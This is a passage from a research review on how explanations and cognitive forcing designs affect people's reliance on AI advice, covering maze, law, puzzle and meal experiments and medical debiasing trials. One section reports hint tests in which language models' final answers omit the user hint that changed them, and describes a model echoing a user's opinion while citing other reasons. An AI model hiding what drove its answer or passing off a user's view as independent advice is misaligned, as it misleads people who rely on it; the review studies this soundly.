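The average effect could be close to zero because some explanations help and others harm, or because the same explanation helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to understand what people do with explanations.

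### Do people read the explanation?

Some researchers think that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without ever examining its content. Vasconcelos and colleagues trace this idea to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues on requests to use a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" made people more likely to agree, even though it gave them no information. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested equally empty explanations in a recommendation system and found that they raised trust nearly as much as real ones.

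This would explain why Bansal and colleagues saw higher agreement with both right and wrong advice. Other results fit less well. If the mere presence of an explanation made people defer, those who saw Casolin and colleagues' highlights should have switched to the AI's advice more often, but their relative AI reliance was, if anything, lower than the control group's. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the clear two-input model reported more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-input black box, but they followed it no more closely. Eiband's experiment measured trust, not reliance.

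The rival account, from Vasconcelos and colleagues, is that people check only when it is worth the effort. An inequality can illustrate this, though it does not come from their paper. Checking pays when:

*chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of a right answer > effort of checking*

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its advice catches three errors in four, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Each check is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 × 50, or 7.5 cents. Someone who values her time at $12 an hour should spend up to about 22 seconds on it. If a right answer earns one cent, she should spend less than half a second, which in practice means accepting the advice unchecked.

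An explanation can change two of these terms, by making an error easier to catch or by reducing the effort of looking for one. If it does neither, people have no reason to use it, however accurately it describes the model. The inequality also implies that people will check less as models improve, because the first term shrinks.

### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, because they could vary how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Participants saw a starting point and four exits, only one of which they could reach, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the route from the start to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The team recruited 731 participants through Prolific across five studies. The standard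 payment was $4 for about 20 minutes.

The first study (340 people) varied difficulty by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. As the team had predicted, highlighting the AI's route made no difference on the easy mazes, because people could solve these at a glance. On the hardest mazes, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy rose too. The team had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes but did not find one.

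**Effort of reading the explanation.** In the second study, 170 new people got the same routes in words ("left, up, right, up"). They overrelied more than the people who had seen highlighted routes, on both medium and hard mazes. The written directions were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlights.

An exploratory analysis also found no more overreliance with explanations than with the AI's suggestion alone, at any level of difficulty. This counts against the idea that people defer to any explanation they see because its presence makes the AI seem competent.

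The third study made the errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it turned blue from that point on. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion. This result is striking, but the group was very small and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions. A program must detect the error before it can turn the line blue, so a working product could withhold the suggestion instead.

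In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, and highlighted routes again reduced overreliance.

The fifth study (76 people) measured how much of their reward people would give up for an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with the AI's suggestion alone, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller amount moved up or down after each choice until it showed what the explanation was worth to that person. Participants gave up about 17 credits more for highlights on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 credits more (roughly two cents) for highlights than for written directions.

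The results mostly support the account, and they show that an explanation can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the account to reinterpret earlier cases in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance. They suggest that judging the tone of a review is so easy that an explanation saves no effort, and that reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question.

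But it is easier to explain results with this account than to predict them. It doesn't specify how hard a maze must be before highlights help, so when the prediction for medium mazes failed, the team could say the mazes hadn't been hard enough. Participants in the first three studies earned no bonus for right answers, so they had no financial reason to check anything. Those who checked must have had other motives, such as enjoying the puzzle, and the studies didn't measure how much those motives mattered to them.

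### Can the explanation settle the answer?

An explanation can prove the AI's answer right in a maze but not in most decisions, and this difference matters more than the mazes' difficulty. A route to the exit proves that the exit is right, and a route through a wall shows that the AI has not found a way out. Highlighted words in a review, by contrast, don't prove anything about its tone. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that common feature-based explanations give only a rough idea of what drove the model's output and may not show whether it is correct.

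Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with Bansal, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. In their view, making the model easier to understand or showing how it reached its output doesn't help unless it also lets her do this. They add that most decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which would limit what better explanation methods can achieve.

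The bird experiment fits this argument well. The similar photographs came without species names, so participants could see that the photographed birds resembled the one in question but not whether they belonged to the species the AI had named. A photograph of a lookalike could therefore make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Participants could check the suggestion against the reference pictures, but the control group had those too.

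The law questions fit as well. To test a two-sentence argument for an answer, a reader has to work through the question and the rival answers, which means doing the task herself. By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues cite work on open-ended factual questions in which some explanations helped people detect errors. A reader who is shown the passage behind an answer can check whether the answer is there, which is usually quicker than searching for the facts herself.

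Anyone could have found the wall by tracing the written maze directions square by square, but few people seem to have done so, presumably because of the work involved. Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation must make verification possible therefore needs to be combined with the cost-benefit account. Verifying the answer must also take much less effort than doing the task unaided. Even then, the explanation may not be needed, as with the easy mazes, where a highlighted route made the answer easy to check but people didn't need the help.

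The apartment result is harder to explain this way. People could not work out an apartment's true value from the weights, but the weights did give them good reason to doubt the prediction. They still missed it, although reading two numbers takes very little effort. A warning with no information about the model helped them more than the weights did, which suggests that some errors persist because people don't think to check. Cognitive forcing functions address that problem more directly than explanations do.

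A loan officer can verify only part of what her decision depends on. She can check a missed payment against the file, but she cannot look up whether the café owner will repay €15,000 over the coming years, and no explanation can show her. If the model makes a bad forecast from an accurate file, none of the checks available to her when she decides will reveal the mistake.

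## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

In earlier experiments, researchers produced explanations such as highlights and similar photographs by applying a separate method to a finished model. A language model can write reasons in ordinary sentences, and chatbots do this by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that chatbots rarely give only an answer. They add supporting details to factual answers and worked steps to mathematical ones, probably because people prefer longer responses and developers tune the models on those preferences.

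The reasons a language model gives read fluently whether or not its answer is right. A line in the prompt can make them longer, more confident or more persuasive, or turn them into a case for the opposite answer. They may also have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer, so Kim and colleagues treat a chatbot's explanation as an argument that the answer is correct rather than an account of why the model gave it.

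### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and easy to understand. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats these as separate qualities and adds a third, utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal such as a better decision.

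Suppose the loan officer types, "I'm inclined to refuse this one. What do you think?" The model recommends refusal because of her remark, but its rationale cites the café owner's debts. The officer looks up the debts, finds the figures correct, and refuses the loan. Her check doesn't reveal that her remark produced the recommendation. If the debts are heavy enough to justify refusal by themselves, this does no harm. If they aren't, she has mistaken her own opinion, repeated by the model, for independent advice.

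Researchers can test for this kind of influence by asking a model the same question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when Chen and colleagues ran this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. These models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was about what the user thinks, they mentioned it 53.9% of the time on average.

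Those figures come mostly from the reasoning trace, the working that some models generate before they answer. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed did. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Part of the gap may arise because an answer is usually much shorter than the trace and leaves most things out. Either way, an officer who sees only the answer will usually not learn that her remark influenced it.

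The exact percentages deserve some caution because Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Some of the switches in a hint test could be random variation, although Young chose settings that reduce it.

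Another test deletes one sentence at a time from the model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary. The answers of two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended more on the steps. But a sentence can be unnecessary without being false. Another sentence may make the same point, and one of the two tasks was judging whether a text is positive or negative, which hardly requires written reasoning.

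*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends models' explanations of their own answers. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, and finds that these explanations do. This is compatible with the results from hints, since an explanation can describe a model's usual pattern and still omit what changed a particular answer. But being able to predict a model's answers isn't enough for someone making a decision. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, the people who could best predict the AI's mistakes were no better protected from them.

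### Longer explanations, greater confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what people infer from an explanation alone. They recruited 301 people through Prolific, gave each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

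The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about reliability in the models' internal confidence.

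In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version was a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both scores are low partly because the experiment assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence.

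The team then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and discriminated better. This result is encouraging but simulated, because no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

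Kim and colleagues studied what people do with advice as well as how confident they are. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants treated contradictions in a response as a warning and looked for sources to check its claims. The team then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the team prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

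Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when they got a consistent explanation or none at all. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these contradictions arose naturally, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Getting an explanation or sources also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

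Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether persuasive language makes matters worse. They recruited 320 people from Prolific. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and decided whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and people could answer only once it was complete, which made it harder to skip.

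Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, although the team had predicted that persuasive language would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Neutral explanations increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, and persuasive ones did so less clearly. Reliance dropped with the extreme versions, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the model was wrong, which may explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model didn't raise accuracy. The problem persisted even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

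### Visual puzzles and law questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison and reports opposite patterns in two tasks. The participants were university students in science and engineering, who earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer.

The first task used visual puzzles from the RAVEN dataset. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine panels, one of them missing, with shapes that follow some rule, and the person picks the missing panel from eight options. In the first study, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. The explanation was a rationale written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for some puzzles and a heatmap from an image-recognition model for others.

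| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it didn't improve their accuracy. These averages combine rationales and heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of the written text. When people disagreed with the AI, those who were least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's in 81.8% of cases, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure.

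In the second study, 100 new students, split into five groups of 20, each did ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5%, and those who also saw a rationale got 57.0%. Those who saw the AI's probability for each of the eight options got 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

The groups differed more on the puzzles that the AI got wrong. Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The error recovery rate was 16.2% (13 of 80) with rationales and 37.5% (30 of 80) with probabilities. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the type of explanation may not have caused it. The rationale group saw answers from Claude, while the probability group saw answers from a network trained on these puzzles, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each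 group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot. A list of probabilities also shows which option came second, which is useful to someone who doubts the first.

For the other task, 80 students answered ten law school admission questions, again in groups of 20 and with an AI that was right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, rationales and probabilities. One group saw the explanations that Bansal and colleagues had adapted from a preparation book.

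| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right advice | Error recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations helped people accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice, as designers had hoped. People who received them scored 12.5 points above the AI alone, which scored 60%. None of the other forms of support brought people up to the AI's score. The study can't establish complementary performance because no group worked without the AI.

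The wording of the prompt may explain much of this success. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four possible answers and presented the output unedited. People who read it could therefore compare the case for the recommended answer with comments on the other three. The probabilities were a weak comparison, because ChatGPT-5 generated them on request and they were often very high when its answer was wrong.

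In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues called their central finding a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They dropped that claim in an August 2026 revision. There they concluded that no form of support was best in both tasks, and that their experiments couldn't show why, because the task, the model, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities all changed together. They also report identical test results for the differences in error recovery and in accuracy on the law questions, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

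The students gave their highest trust ratings to the forms of support that went with the best scores, which were probabilities in the puzzles and the language model's explanations in the law questions. Yet the first version also described trust and perceived clarity as poor guides to performance.

### Giving both sides

If the law students did better because of the comments on the rival answers, an explanation that argues both for and against the AI's answer might help elsewhere. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that participants mostly could not solve. The participants had finished high school, and the eight problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges. Participants judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answer to each problem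 was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were correct.

The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The researchers measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

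| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is an improvement. Two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, and chance alone would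 often produce a gap of seven points.

The ratings give a clearer result. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so the argument could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

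### Where checking explains the results, and where it doesn't

Some of these findings fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps only if it lets the reader verify the answer. In Kim and colleagues' study, people could check the response against outside sources, and anyone who reads closely can spot a contradiction, even without knowing the subject. But in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no argument could show whether a particular student had passed, and the explanations did not improve accuracy. The law questions also contain everything needed to answer them.

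But the same was true of Bansal and colleagues' law questions, where explanations did not help. Vasconcelos and colleagues blamed the effort of reading the arguments, but Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that this effort depends on the kind of argument. Short comments on all four answers may make them quicker to compare, whereas a defence of one answer leaves the reader to assess the other three. An experiment could test this by having the same model write both kinds of explanation for the same questions, but Cohen and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

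The visual puzzles fit this view less well. Everything needed to check a rationale was on the screen, yet people with rationales rarely recovered from the AI's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal explanation into a picture takes extra mental work. The maze results are consistent with this, since highlighted routes helped and written directions did not. So explanations may need to be easy to check in the same form as the task, with a drawing for a spatial problem and text for a verbal one. This is a reasonable guess, but it was made after the results were known.

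Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that extra words made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Verification and effort don't explain this harm, because people who can't check a rationale, or don't find it worth checking, should ignore it and do about as well as they would with the bare answer. The results favour the older idea that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, although the maze experiments had seemed to count against it. In a maze, people can see at a glance that a route through a wall is wrong. A fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar subject has few visible faults, so people may fall back on how competent it sounds.

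Fluent explanations may also discourage people from checking the evidence available to them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren and colleagues asked non-experts to judge factual claims with help from an AI, and made the evidence behind its verdicts easy to open. People relied on the evidence in every condition, but opened it less often when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if wrong answers come with explanations that look wrong, but readers have no such reason to check the evidence when the explanation for a wrong answer is convincing.

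## What is a cognitive forcing function, and does it reduce overreliance?

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick judgement by adding a step to the decision, without changing the explanation. The loan officer might have to enter her own decision before seeing the model's recommendation on the café owner's loan (a decide-first design), click a button to ask for the recommendation (on-demand), or wait a fixed time for it to appear (waiting).

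These steps give her no new information about the café owner, so they can help only if she could have caught the mistake herself but would not otherwise have tried.

### From the emergency department

The idea began in medicine. Pat Croskerry, a medical educator, argued in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to prevent them. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray of a hand may stop looking and miss a dislocated finger joint in the same picture. A doctor who knows about this trap can make it a rule to look for a second injury whenever she finds one. Croskerry called such rules cognitive forcing strategies. He wanted doctors and students to learn them in advance and apply them by monitoring their own thinking.

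Such a rule works only if the doctor remembers to use it. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a wider range of forcing functions, some of which don't rely on memory. A hospital that removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards makes one kind of fatal mistake impossible there. Less strict forcing functions include checklists and rules that forbid a diagnosis until the doctor has ruled out a more dangerous one. The mildest is advice to look for evidence against one's first impression. The review lists planned time-outs during surgery as a workplace strategy, though it notes that its categories overlap.

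The evidence behind these techniques was uneven. Checklists had reduced bloodstream infections from catheters, and deaths and complications after surgery. But reminding staff to carry out known procedures is different from making a doctor doubt her diagnosis. Croskerry and colleagues listed no published examples for ruling out the worst case. They also had none for some emergency physicians' habit of assessing patients before reading the nurse's notes, which closely resembles a decide-first design.

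Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice and distinguished it more sharply from debiasing training. They use "cognitive forcing function" for something that takes effect while a person is deciding, whereas training happens beforehand and leaves people to apply it later. Medical researchers use "cognitive forcing" for both, so a trial with those words in its title may have tested either.

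### Mixed results in medicine

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested whether training in these strategies reduces bias in diagnosis. At McMaster University in Canada, 145 senior medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, including the habit of stopping at the first finding, and another 46 did not. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed test cases on a computer.

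On cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second. On cases with only one, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others wrongly named a second. When the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it. None of the differences was significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. The researchers assigned whole teaching groups to the seminar rather than randomising individual students. The result gives little support to a single seminar and doesn't show what would have happened if the software had prompted students to look again.

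O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW. They recruited doctors and medical students online and randomly assigned them to solve ten cases with or without it. After each case, the checklist group had to work through four prompts before going on, which asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right, and the control group got 3.1.

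Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. But in the trial, the checklist group spent about 24.5 minutes on the cases and the control group about 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through the prompts. Most of those who started the trial dropped out, leaving 76 participants instead of the roughly 168 planned, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

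Other results are more favourable. *Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors* (Lambe, 2018) includes a systematic review that Lambe and her colleagues published in 2016. Many of the interventions in the review had some effect. Guided reflection, in which a doctor goes back over a diagnosis in set steps, was the most consistently successful and did better than checklists, cognitive forcing strategies and teaching. But when Lambe tested guided reflection on senior medical students, it had little effect on their accuracy, and they seldom changed their minds.

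Experience may account for some of the disagreement. According to *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (2016), reflection improved the accuracy of residents, who have already qualified as doctors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that students may have too little experience to diagnose by intuition, so there would be no quick judgement to interrupt.

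A more basic objection is that many diagnostic errors come from a lack of knowledge, which extra time to think can't supply. *Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro and Norman, 2013) concluded that neither slowing doctors down nor teaching them about biases reduces errors, while helping them apply relevant knowledge has had some success. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman et al., 2016) describes the benefit of reorganising knowledge as small but consistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do.

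This objection is weaker when the quick judgement is to accept a machine's answer. A doctor who misses a rare disease may not know enough to diagnose it, however long she thinks, but a person who accepts a wrong recommendation may know how to find the right answer and not have looked for it.

### Precursors in computing

Researchers had tried parts of a forcing function in computer systems before anyone applied the medical term to them. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply delaying an algorithm's output improved people's accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the model's assessment. People who saw it at the start seemed to anchor on it, meaning they adjusted their own judgement too little from that starting point.

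The case for on-demand advice came from research on recommendations to consumers. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found in 2004 that people may resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts what they already think. Letting people ask for advice might avoid this resistance and so reduce underreliance. Buçinca and colleagues, however, hoped mainly to reduce overreliance, because they thought people would study an explanation more closely if they had asked to see it.

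### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not in the picture and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper doesn't cover, which left 199 for the analysis. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus.

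Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised, named one to remove, and offered four ranked replacements. The explanation showed how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. For example, given a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, it might leave rice off the list and recommend replacing the broccoli.

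The experiment compared six designs:

- **No AI.** Participants saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation.** The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.
- **Uncertainty.** This was the same as the explanation design, with a line stating the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.
- **On-demand.** The suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
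- **Decide-first.** Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Waiting.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The researchers expected each forcing design to work in a different way. People who asked for an explanation would read it, people who had already answered would wonder why if the AI disagreed, and people who had to wait would use the time to form a guess that they could then check. Everyone answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

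The main comparison pools the two designs with an immediate explanation and the three forcing designs:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Identified the main carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Got the full decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on the full decision | | 30% | 26% |
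| **All questions** | | | |
| Identified the main carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the full decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On the questions that the AI got wrong, people working without AI identified the main source about half the time. With an immediate explanation, that fell to 8%. These errors were easy to check, since anyone who compared the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph could have seen that something was missing, and many participants evidently knew enough to answer without the AI. The forcing designs raised the figure to 27%, reversing a little less than half of the drop in accuracy. They also reduced overreliance on this part of the task from 64% to 48%. Both changes were significant.

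On the full decision, people with forcing designs were again right more often when the AI was wrong, but overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance. This measure counts people as following the AI only if they chose both its ingredient and its replacement. Someone who agreed to replace the broccoli but chose a different replacement from the AI's counts as having made an independent mistake. About half of those who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient seem to have done this, so the measure misses much of the reliance. The choice of which ingredient to remove is a better measure of overreliance.

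### Why total accuracy didn't improve

Across all the questions, people got 35% of the full decisions right with immediate explanations and 33% with forcing, a difference that was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, and they acknowledge that it did not.

The averages suggest this is because forcing helped a lot on the few questions where the AI was wrong and hurt slightly on the many where it was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. Working back from the averages, people identified the main source on those questions about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and about 67% with forcing. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but it fits the pattern of Maria and Tom, the two loan officers with equal accuracy and opposite errors. If both effects held for other AIs, which they may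 not, forcing would start to lower accuracy at identifying the source once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

So forcing may have made people more sceptical in general without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A design that showed the immediate explanation but hid the AI entirely on a random 46% of questions would also lead people to identify the source 27% of the time when the AI was wrong. Over all questions, however, they would identify it only about 50% of the time, compared with 57% with forcing. The forcing designs therefore seem to have kept more of the benefit of correct advice than random hiding would have.

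Even so, everyone would have scored higher by copying the AI, which was right on 75% of the questions. With or without forcing, most of the wrong full decisions were on questions where the AI was right. Some of these errors may reflect taste more than distrust, because the AI offered four replacements and a participant who preferred the second got no credit for choosing it.

### Do people dislike being made to think?

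The paper's best-known secondary claim is that people like the most effective designs least. Its abstract states that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, give only limited support for this:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
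| Trust in the AI's suggestions | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Difficulty of the task | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations. With forcing, they trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it, but neither difference was significant, and the task seemed no harder to them. They preferred either kind of AI help to none.

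The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task difficult tended to be better at spotting the main carbohydrate source in those cases. But these correlations could arise even if every design were equally popular, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it even when it is wrong, and people who notice its mistakes tend to trust it less. People who liked the system more also tended to be worse at identifying the source when the AI was right. Careless participants who gave generous ratings might explain that result, but making people think harder about bad advice wouldn't.

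A designer still has good reason to expect resistance. Participants used each forcing design for only 13 questions in a single session, but a loan officer who had to wait 30 seconds for each of 100 recommendations would lose 50 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation. That would require a way to predict which cases those are.

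### Who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether cognitive forcing widened the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. Participants answered four questions from the standard need-for-cognition questionnaire, and the researchers split them at the median score. The group with high need for cognition was already better at the task, so a larger benefit for them would widen the gap.

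| Immediate explanation → forcing | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the source when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got the full decision right when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

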